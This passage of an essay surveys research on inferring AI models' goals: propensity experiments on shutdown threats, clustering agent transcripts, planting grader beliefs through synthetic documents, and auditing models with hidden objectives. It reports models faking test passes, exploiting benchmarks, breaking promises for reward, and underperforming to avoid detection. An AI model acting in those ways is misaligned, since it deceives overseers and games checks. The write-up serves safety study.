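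Part of the dispute was about words. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent cannot hold a plan together, which the ratio does not measure. One author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They later revised their blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The dispute left the finding about length largely unchanged, and the essay accepts that the paper could have reported it honestly.

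### Consistent errors without a goal, and goals without consistent errors

Consistent errors, like orderly choices, are evidence against noise, but they need not be aimed at a goal. A false fact learned in training, a misread instruction or a habit could each produce the same wrong answer in every run, and error-incoherence would then be low.

An agent that deviates consistently can look inconsistent if an investigator records its methods separately. Suppose an agent always fakes a pass on its test suite, and uses four methods equally often: skipping tests, editing them, special-casing their inputs and overriding a comparison. If the investigator records the method, the average squared error is 2, of which 0.75 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.375. If the investigator records only whether the agent fixed the bug or faked the pass, the variance for the same behaviour is zero. The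 choice of what to record matters in practice, because OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 spread their violations over four methods in *ImpossibleBench*.

Hägele and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they let models answer the safety questions in their own words. They converted each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured how far the embeddings scattered. The scatter increased with reasoning length. But two answers can differ in wording and emphasis and still recommend the same thing. Without a defined correct answer, the researchers also could not measure bias to compare with the variance.

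### Twelve changes to the environment

Scatter across situations can also have a pattern. An agent that misbehaves in 20% of runs may do so at random, or mainly when misbehaviour would serve some purpose. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried to separate these possibilities at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

They built 11 environments in which a model could take an action that people there would disapprove of. In one, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI. They then varied 12 features of the situation, called factors, independently of one another:

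| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| The instructions give the AI a goal | The instructions tell it to avoid unwanted actions |
| People in the scenario have a conflicting goal | The instructions encourage independence or consultation |
| Someone plans to replace or restrict the AI | The instructions suggest how to reason |
| A person will review its actions | The environment contains more irrelevant material |
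| The unwanted action would work | The date changes |
| People can read its reasoning | The label for its reasoning section changes |

If a goal drives the misbehaviour, factors relevant to that goal should predict when it occurs. An assistant that suppresses the message to keep running should do so more often when it faces replacement and less often when suppression would achieve nothing, but the date should make no difference. These changes are more informative than a raw rate, because a low rate of interference with shutdown might mean that a model has little tendency to preserve itself, or only that it avoids interfering with procedures people have set up.

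Järviniemi and colleagues estimated the effects with a logistic regression:

odds of misbehaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor's current setting. Each factor therefore multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%, and a rate of 50% to 60%.

To calculate how much of the behaviour the strategic factors explained, they compared the regression's fit with and without those factors. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 units if they enter the regression before the non-strategic ones and 50 if they enter after. The average is 55, so their share of the total improvement is 55%.

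The study collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The evidence was sufficient to estimate the share for 17 models. Most estimates fell between 30% and 70%, and the average was slightly over half. The share showed no clear trend with capability. A different list of factors could have given a different split, as UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges, so the individual effects are more useful than the total.

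Giving the AI a goal and creating a conflict with that goal each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5. When either factor had a clear effect in a given model and environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Explicit instructions to avoid unwanted actions or to consult people also had large effects. Threats had less consistent effects, and human review had even weaker ones.

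The factor closest to a direct test of goal pursuit was whether the action would work, and it had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence against models being strongly driven by consequences rather than by the story's more prominent features. They are rightly cautious, because the prompts often discussed threats and conflicts over several paragraphs, while the sign that an action would fail might be a single calendar entry. A model that overlooked the entry would behave the same way in both versions even if it were strongly driven by consequences.

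Some of the apparent goal pursuit also depended on what counted as misbehaviour. In one environment, a user tells the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as a violation. The Claude 4.5 models almost never violated the instruction without a goal conflict, but when there was a conflict they often held the email back and asked the user to confirm, which a conscientious assistant might also do. When the researchers removed this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models, and the explanation for those models' behaviour shifted substantially towards non-strategic factors.

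The first versions of the environments typically produced no violations, so Järviniemi and colleagues revised them until some appeared. Such tuning can create false effects. If someone keeps adjusting a scenario that includes a threat until a model misbehaves, removing the threat will probably reduce the misbehaviour simply because nobody tuned the scenario without it. The researchers guarded against this by trying each revision on randomly chosen settings and models. The environments are still unusual, however, so the overall violation rate of 21% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Some models also noticed that the environments were artificial. Claude Opus 4.5 suspected or considered that it was in a test in 30% of the transcripts the researchers scanned.

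UK AISI concludes in its summary that misbehaviour in such scenarios is partly a sign of genuine misalignment, but the paper says that its methods give no direct evidence on that question. The paper's more cautious position seems right. In many runs the goal came from the instructions, so an agent that violates a norm to serve it may be overpursuing an assignment. A conflict may also make an opportunity for misbehaviour more noticeable without giving the model a reason to take it. Still, the study shows that much of the variation between runs was a response to the situation, so an investigator should check what differed between the runs before dismissing scattered deviations as noise.

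### Sorting transcripts into groups

Unlike varying factors, behavioural clustering can start without any idea of what might matter. An analyst collects transcripts, describes each action or converts it to an embedding, and uses an algorithm to group similar actions. A person or a language model then reads examples from each group and names the group.

In Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, the analysis proceeds as follows:

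1. Split each transcript into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. Have a language model summarise the purpose of each action, leaving out details of the particular project.
3. Convert the summaries to embeddings and arrange them on a two-dimensional map.
4. Compare how densely two or more sets of runs fill each part of the map, and send a person to the places where they differ.

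The sets might be different models on one benchmark, or one model on two versions of a task. At any point on the map, the comparison is

difference = density of this set − average density of the other sets

The second step matters because raw text tends to group by project. A reviewer looking for one known exploit had to read an average of 31 actions before reaching an example without the summaries, and 3 with them.

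Zhong and colleagues used the tool to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of commands that searched the project's history, where it found the deleted code and copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. A language-model judge would probably have missed this. Claude Opus 4.6 classified a similar command from another benchmark as routine until Zhong and colleagues gave it a report of the exploit.

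### How researchers have checked the groups

A clustering algorithm will return groups whether or not the data contain any, so the results need checking. The fall in scores on Commit0 is one of the better checks because it confirms that the behaviour in the cluster was producing the result. Zhong and colleagues also rediscovered two known exploits without guidance. Across three datasets, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order reached a confirmed example after 1, 4 and 3 actions on average, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. These tests show that the clusters help people find misbehaviour quickly, but not why the agents misbehaved. A model that copies from a project's history may be seeking a score, pursuing the task too far, or treating the history as a legitimate source.

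Other checks are statistical. *FailureScope* (2026) grouped benchmark tasks largely by which models failed them and reported a silhouette score of 0.119. This score runs from −1 to 1 and compares each item's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A score of 0.119 means the groups overlap heavily, but a permutation test indicated that the structure was stronger than the models' individual failure rates would produce. Even a real pattern like this does not necessarily reflect the models' aims, since some groups combined general-knowledge questions with programming problems, which have little in common except the models that fail them.

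Another approach is to check the descriptions. *ProbeAgent* (2026) accepts a description of a failure only if it fits every case in the group and none of the most similar cases outside it. Otherwise the group stays unresolved. This rule is sensible because similar failures can have different causes, but the same language model writes the descriptions and judges whether they fit. *OmicsBench* (2026), which tests agents on biological data, set aside three clusters that turned out to contain no failures by the agents. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) relies on a person to decide which of two groups represents reward hacking. Its algorithm always produces two groups, so it could not reveal three different reasons for a model's deviations.

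Only a few studies compare groups whose objectives the researchers know. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) had language models play Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden werewolves. In each game, one player received one of three objectives: help its own team, survive regardless of who wins, or make its own team lose. The researchers embedded the reasoning that players wrote before speaking and clustered it separately for each model and role. The clusters mostly matched the objectives. The main exception was the werewolf role, in which surviving and helping the team require largely the same actions.

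Clustering the players' public statements worked much less well than clustering their reasoning, and largely failed to separate the objectives. This is a problem for anyone who can see only an agent's outputs. The result for reasoning may also overstate how well the method works. A model told to survive is likely to write about survival, so the clusters could reflect the wording of its instructions, and a model whose objective came from training would have no such wording to repeat.

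Counting one well-chosen action distinguished the objectives better than clustering public talk. The doctor in the game can protect one player each night. Doctors played by Qwen 3.5 protected themselves 5.7% of the time when helping the team, 17.1% when sabotaging it and 38.0% when trying only to survive. Self-protection is informative because it directly helps the doctor survive, which is one of the objectives. The count distinguished objectives less clearly for Gemma 4, whose doctors protected themselves 59.7% of the time as saboteurs and 70.3% as survivors.

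### A shared outcome or a shared form

Embeddings group actions that look or sound alike, so they may separate actions that have the same target. When Zhong and colleagues analysed GPT-5's attempts at impossible coding tasks, the cheating formed several clusters, including edits to tests, special cases for particular inputs, and hidden variables that counted how often a function had run. An analyst who treated each cluster as a separate tendency would have missed that all of them produced a false pass.

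Deviations that look alike can also have different results. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent earned a small reward for each message it sent and learned to send duplicates. It then began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Clustering by form would group the messages with the diary entries, but a reward-seeking explanation would fit only the messages. The diary entries look more like a habit that spread to a similar situation. It can be just as hard to infer a motive from a single act. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), an agent with an assigned evil character and a preference for speed chose to protect someone and justified the choice as urgent.

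An analyst can therefore sort the same deviations again by outcome. Suppose a coding agent's 100 deviations consist of 40 skipped tests, 35 special cases and 25 deleted log files. Sorting by form gives three groups, but sorting by outcome puts the skipped tests and special cases together, since both make the test suite pass. This is weak evidence of a target, because the user had asked for a passing suite and most of the agent's ordinary actions also lead to one. The analyst needs to compare the deviations with runs in which the agent did not deviate, and above all with tasks where a passing suite and the suspected target require different actions.

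The order of events can also help. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that assigns every step of an agent's run to a cluster, so that analysts can study how agents move from one kind of step to another. An investigator could look for runs in which one method failed and check whether the agent then tried another way of reaching the same result. This check would depend on the quality of the clusters, and Dar warns that long passages of irrelevant code can distort them and that old categories may fit new behaviour badly. Published studies have used clustering mainly to find misbehaviour or catalogue errors, and there is still very little evidence that it can recover a target nobody knew about beforehand.

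## Changing what a model believes its grader wants

When an agent fakes a passing test suite, it may be trying to satisfy the user who asked for one or the grader that rewards one. Sorting its deviations by outcome doesn't distinguish these motives, because both lead to a passing suite. A more direct test is to change what the agent believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

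### When both motives produce the same behaviour

A reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, such as honest reports. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that training cannot separate the two either. Developers usually correct a wrong proxy by adding training cases where the proxy and the real objective call for different behaviour. This worked for the CoinRun agent, and it should work for another system they mention, a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. It can fail against reward-seeking because the grader scores the added cases too, so a model that correctly predicts the score still gets the highest one.

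The simplest way to separate the motives is to describe a grader in the prompt, which sometimes works. Researchers asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a version saved during training) for a random odd number, and included stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and returned 4.

But a capable model may not believe what it reads in a prompt, which, as calculated earlier, greatly weakens the test. It may also recognize the statement as a test and try to please whoever it thinks is really grading it. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, which makes a reward-seeker look like a loyal assistant. GPT-5.5 also took a conflict between the user and the grader for a test, and submitted the code the user would want. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so they show that the problem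 occurs but not how often.

Reading the chain of thought is not enough either. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at one in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions must have come without any written reasoning about a grader.

### Planting a belief with false documents

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. Their method, contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, works as follows:

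1. Write a description of a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers one coding style.
2. Have a language model extract facts from the description and expand them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. Do the same for a second authority that prefers the opposite style.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the model on both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in total, by predicting the next token as in pretraining.
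5. Swap the two authorities' preferences and fine-tune a second copy.
6. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning any of this, and count how often each uses the style.

The second authority was the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or European Union law. The European Union version was a control, based on an invented "Digital Code Clarity Act" that the researchers expected to matter least. The styles were deliberately trivial: building a list with a list comprehension (a compact one-line form in Python) or an explicit loop, using single or double quotation marks, and having code recover from errors or stop at once. A typical fake document, the script of a programming video, claimed that solutions with list comprehensions had a 96% pass rate on quality checks. The researchers included no documents that showed an AI acting on such a preference, because the model might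 simply have copied that behavior.

The researchers added the second authority because a simpler version failed. They first planted one authority's preference at a time in models they had trained to please a known authority, and the models shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The researchers found the cause in the models' reasoning. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started writing comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer. A perfectly loyal assistant could make a similar inference by treating a fact about the grader as a clue to what its users want.

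### The grader gap

Putting the authorities in conflict blocks that inference, because the model also learns that the user wants the opposite. The measure, called the grader gap, is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

G is the grader, D is the other authority, f is the style, and R is the share of a copy's valid answers that use that style. If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its valid answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

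A simple model shows what the subtraction removes. Suppose a copy's log-odds of using the style are the sum of a baseline b, a pull g towards the grader's preference, and a pull d towards the other authority's:

first copy: b + g − d

second copy: b − g + d

difference: 2(g − d)

Anything that affects both copies equally is part of b and cancels, including an old habit of writing comprehensions and any extra use that comes from having read thousands of documents about them. The remaining difference is relative, so a gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both authorities or that it follows both equally. A large gap against EU law is weaker evidence than the same gap against users or developers, because the law probably has little influence on the model. The model could also infer that its users agree with the grader, which would bring back belief transfer.

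Most of the results are in log-odds, as in this simple model, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 46% to 54% are both 8 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by more than five and the second by about 1.4.

### Style and honesty during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the released model. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

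Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against all three opponents, each with a posterior probability of 1.000. Gaps between the other authorities, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to any authority it had read about. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on a set of agentic programming exercises and on one that mixed coding with moral dilemmas. The researchers do not know why, but the models may have recalled the planted facts less often on those two.

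Later checkpoints might also have absorbed the documents better, which would enlarge every pull. The flat results for the other authorities don't rule this out, because those gaps were so close to zero that doubling them would have made little difference. The researchers separately examined this possibility and the effect of longer reasoning, and found that neither adequately explained the growth.

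They then planted beliefs about honesty. In one version, the model was led to believe that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, they swapped these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke this promise, and the gaps calculated from those shares.

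| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | About 68 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen the documents. The belief that the grader rewards completion seems to have matched what the model already assumed, and only the opposite belief changed its behaviour much. At the early checkpoint, the rate fell well below its starting level with either set of documents. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general.

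In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments. It then reasoned that its grader would run unit tests and fail an honest admission, so it made the promise and broke it. Some of the effect could come from familiarity, because the documents described similar dilemmas. But in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, the planted belief again made little difference early in training and a large difference late. A run of honest reports from the late checkpoint would therefore be weak evidence of how the model would behave if it came to believe that its grader had stopped rewarding honesty.

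### Checking the method on models with known motives

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they gave the model a workspace containing conflicting preferences and told it to act for one authority. They kept the runs where it did, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that authority appeared to be its own goal, and fine-tuned the model on the edited runs.

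On short Python problems, every gap favoured the authority the model was trained to please. The grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But on the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and training shifted it towards users, but not enough to reverse the lean. Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself is therefore safer than relying on the sign of a single gap.

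A second check used models that already cheated. Reward hacking does not imply reward-seeking, since it can come from habit, and a reward-seeker may behave impeccably if it believes its grader rewards that. Still, extensive hackers are more likely than other models to be reward-seekers. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks by rewarding any solution that passed the unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured their gaps for list comprehensions on short Python problems, averaged over the three opponents:

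| Model | Gap before hacking training | Gap after hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

A model that had only learned to edit test files would have no reason to adopt a grader's preferences about list comprehensions, and the planted documents never mentioned the hacks. The large rise for gpt-oss-120b is therefore good evidence that it had learned something broader than a specific hack. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more explicitly, which matches the difference in the gaps. But the fictional grader and leadership belonged to OpenAI, and Kimi K2.5 comes from another company, so it may have had less reason to respond to either.

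### Evidence from other models

The trend in o3 comes from one training run. The first attempt to find it elsewhere, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning may therefore not always increase reward-seeking. However, Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup rather than a lack of reward-seeking.

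Anthropic has reported related signs in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany a model's release. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that reads the model's internal activations. Højmark and colleagues report that this monitor found signatures of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. According to the card for Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them for reward, and this difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's representation of a grader lowered its training reward, though the card describes the changes in behaviour as mostly superficial matters of style and presentation.

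Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation organisation METR tested the model's behaviour and found that it had put exploits into intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

These findings make reward-seeking more plausible but don't measure it. A model can notice a grader without basing its behavior on it, just as a student can know that an essay will be marked and still write what they think is true. The researchers similarly distinguish reward-seeking from metagaming, which means reasoning about oversight from outside a scenario's story. A model might reason this way and then act against the grader's preference.

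### What the gap leaves open

Fine-tuning changes the model, but the conclusions are about the original. Some fine-tuned copies produced garbled text that never stopped, so the documents clearly changed more than the intended belief in some cases. The researchers discarded the garbled answers. The checks on models with known motives suggest that the gap still reflects the original model. But the researchers did not test the models on a broad range of unrelated prompts before and after fine-tuning, which would have shown how much else had changed.

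The method also requires the model to have a concept that matches the fictional grader. Bronson Schoen, one of the study's authors, observes that models in many environments reason about a literal "grader" and search for it. They also reason more generally about what kind of grader a type of task is likely to have, and do not seem to draw a strict line between graded and ungraded settings. A planted belief about one named grader may capture only part of this reasoning. The tasks were mostly short, and models seem to have more trouble recalling planted facts in complex environments, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on an agent that spends days on a project. More capable models might also notice that someone has planted the belief.

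Even a perfect measurement would not show why a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by that dependence, whatever the reason for it. One model may value approval for its own sake, while another may want it only so that its developers will leave its goals unchanged. Both side with the grader while it has power over them, so both could have the same gap. They would behave differently once the grader could no longer affect anything the second model cared about.

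### Reward-seekers and other fitness-seekers

Redwood Research's term "fitness-seekers" covers models that want to do well in training and evaluation. A reward-seeker, in Redwood's narrower sense, is a fitness-seeker that wants a high score on the current task. Others might want training to reinforce each action they take, or want developers to deploy their version of the model. During ordinary training, the same behaviour serves all of these aims, as well as a schemer's aim of long-term power. The table lists the deviations a model with each aim would favour if it believed its situation had changed.

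| What the model wants | Graders record scores but nobody will ever use them | Steps taken with one tool count towards the score but not towards training | A lower score would get this version deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score on the task | Still chases the score | Uses the tool if it helps | Chases the higher score |
| Reinforcement of its actions | Has no reason to chase the score | Switches to a tool that counts | Does whatever training will reinforce |
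| Deployment of its version | Has no reason to chase the score | Uses the tool if it helps deployment | Accepts the lower score |
| Long-term power | Has no reason to chase the score | Uses whichever tool serves its plan | Accepts the lower score if deployment helps its plan |

Deviations are most revealing when a model accepts a lower score. Suppose an agent deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities because a high score would block its release. It isn't seeking the score, though it may well be seeking deployment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a real case that is harder to classify. The model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple score-maximiser would have submitted the perfect solution. The choice fits a model that wants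 to avoid getting caught, but avoiding detection could protect its final grade, its deployment or some other goal.

Planted documents could in principle create the conditions in each column of the table, but the published experiments changed only which style or conduct the grader preferred. A large gap in those experiments is therefore compatible with any of the four aims. The last two would be especially hard to tell apart, because deployment is useful for most plans that extend beyond training.

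### Which traits training tends to favour

An investigator also needs a prior, an estimate of how probable reward-seeking was before the test. One way to get it is to study which traits reinforcement learning spreads. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a formula from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of a model's attempts, each batch of training changes its log-odds by approximately

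2c × g × p(1 − p)

Here g is the reward advantage of attempts that show the behaviour over those that do not, and c is a constant for the training procedure. A behaviour with a positive g spreads, but slowly while it is rare. At 1% of attempts, its log-odds grow about 25 times more slowly than at 50% for the same g. The report found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped to predict its later frequency, and that the earlier frequency and the reward advantage together predicted it better than the earlier frequency alone.

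Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

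Suppose a training run has 100 batches. If they all come from one environment, a habit suited to that environment and a general strategy of working out what the grader wants can each gain from all 100. If the batches are split evenly across 50 environments, a habit that works in only one of them gains from two batches, while the general strategy can still gain from all 100. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar conclusion using a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training was varied enough.

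Doing what the developers intend also works across many environments. Varied training therefore makes it less likely that a model learned a collection of narrow habits, but it does not by itself favour reward-seeking over the intended objective. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders make mistakes that a model can exploit. So an investigator would want to know how often graders made such mistakes in training as well as how varied the training was, though outsiders can rarely find out either.

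The prior sets the starting odds in Bayes' rule. Suppose a model's grader gap is ten times as probable if the model is a reward-seeker as it is otherwise. Starting odds of 1 to 4 would then give a probability of about 71% that the model is a reward-seeker. Even odds, which long and varied training with easily fooled graders might justify, would give about 91%. The choice of starting odds matters most when the test is weak. A prior based on training also applies to the model as a whole, so any single skipped test could still come from a habit or a misreading. Investigators must also avoid counting evidence twice. Someone who expects reward-seeking in heavily trained models because of the o3 experiments cannot also use those results as fresh evidence about o3.

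## Planted objectives: what audits and internal readings recover

Nobody knows for certain what the late o3 checkpoint was pursuing, so nobody can check whether the inference from the grader gap was right. To measure how often such inferences are right, researchers need models whose objectives they already know. They plant a specific objective by training a model to pursue it, then give the model to investigators who do not know what the objective is. The model is called a model organism, and the exercise is called an auditing game. These games are the main way of comparing methods that use only a model's behaviour with methods that read its internal activations.

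### The model that put chocolate in omelettes

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the planted objective was a form of reward-seeking. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through documents written by a language model, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this, because the only thing connecting the 52 behaviours is the claim that reward models give them high scores. At first the model readily admitted to seeking high scores. The researchers trained it not to, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

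Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. One team had no access to the training data, while the others could search a representative sample. After an open-ended period, each team received an example of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other bad behaviours with the same cause.

Auditors got clues from talking to the model, but no explanation. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, replied vaguely that chocolate added depth of flavour. When auditors asked it to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they wrote the first words of its answer for it, as if it were planning in a hidden scratchpad, it sometimes continued with a reminder to itself not to mention reward models.

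The three teams with access to the training data found the objective and the list of errors, and the team without access failed. The successful teams first found the very small part of the data that described the errors, and could then read the list there or ask the model what it knew about reward models. The best-performing team found these documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher, using a tool that reads the model's activations.

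Four teams are too few to show which methods work best. The game was also easier than a real investigation in one respect, because an objective that arises by accident may have no small set of documents that explains it.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. At each layer and each token (a word or part of a word), a language model produces a long list of them. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, the list has 2,880 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results:

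score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

To train a probe, researchers collect a model's activations on labelled examples, such as prompts that do and do not mention a grader. They adjust the probe's weights until it gives positive scores to examples with one label and negative scores to examples with the other. If the probe also classifies new examples correctly, the activations contain information about the label.

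A model may not use the information that a probe reads from its activations. Suppose two activations are always 1 when the prompt mentions a grader and 0 when it doesn't, but later layers respond only to the second. A probe that reads the first will always be right, but changing that activation won't affect what the model does.

Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations and watching the behaviour. Steering adds a direction v, scaled by a strength α:

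h → h + αv

Ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along a direction u, which has length 1:

h → h − (h·u)u

If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), ablation leaves (0, 4). If a behaviour disappears after ablation and the model otherwise works normally, the behaviour depended on something in that direction. Steering is slightly weaker evidence, because a strong push can produce behaviour that the model's own activations would never cause. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, since the model may hold the same information in other layers or at other tokens.

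These difficulties arose in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which combined behavioural tests with probes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid described in text, one step at a time, towards a goal square. They assigned the goal and could calculate the best move in every position. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to the agent's performance, which is evidence against a simple habit such as favouring one side.

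Some of the agent's errors did have a direction. When the researchers added a key to the grid but no door for it to open, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They then asked whether the agent's errors in the ordinary grids came from a false picture of the grid. They trained probes to identify the contents of each cell from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. On 11 by 11 grids, linear probes reached only 39.1% accuracy, while a small neural network probe reached 75.7%. The neural network probe located the agent and the goal only roughly and often missed walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the map the probe decoded.

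This is consistent with misreading causing many of the errors, but the evidence is weaker than the percentage makes it look. Some of the matches would occur by chance, because the agent has only four possible moves and sometimes more than one is optimal. Overall, the agent's moves also fitted the real grid somewhat better than the decoded one.

The researchers also ran preliminary interventions, replacing activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal was in a different place. Replacing them in a single layer, at the kind of tokens the probes had read, did not change the agent's choices. Replacing them in all layers at once did, but only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. The activations contained a rough map, but the experiments did not show that the agent used the version the probes had read.

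### Features and activation differences

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders, which Beigi and colleagues used to break a reward into features, avoid this when researchers apply them to a language model's own activations:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Here each feature is a direction in the model's activations, with a strength, so researchers can ablate it or use it to steer the model. A person or a language model names each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

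Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in a sparse autoencoder's training requires its features to be understandable. A name can also fit the passages that activate a feature while describing only something that occurs alongside what the feature represents. Šekrst and Geld regard intervention as the best available check. In an experiment they describe, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before the answer. When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

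In the 2025 auditing game, the best-performing team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature was most active on the training documents about errors in reward models. Anthropic found these documents equally well by entering the same sentence into an ordinary search that ranked the training data by similarity of meaning, so the team's result may not show that it extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

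The features were more useful for explaining a single deviation. Searching the data with the chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote that recipe were for errors in reward models. Switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is much stronger evidence about why the model deviated than finding the documents, because it connects the behaviour to what the model had learned about its grader.

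*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test on two other models. Researchers planted three objectives in each, including promoting an invented dessert brand and advocating the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles. Suppressing the features they recovered reduced how often the models expressed these objectives from 100% to zero. Intervening only while the models processed the prompt had no effect, even at much greater strength, so the features mattered while the models generated their answers.

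A simpler approach is to subtract. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning as follows:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated text.
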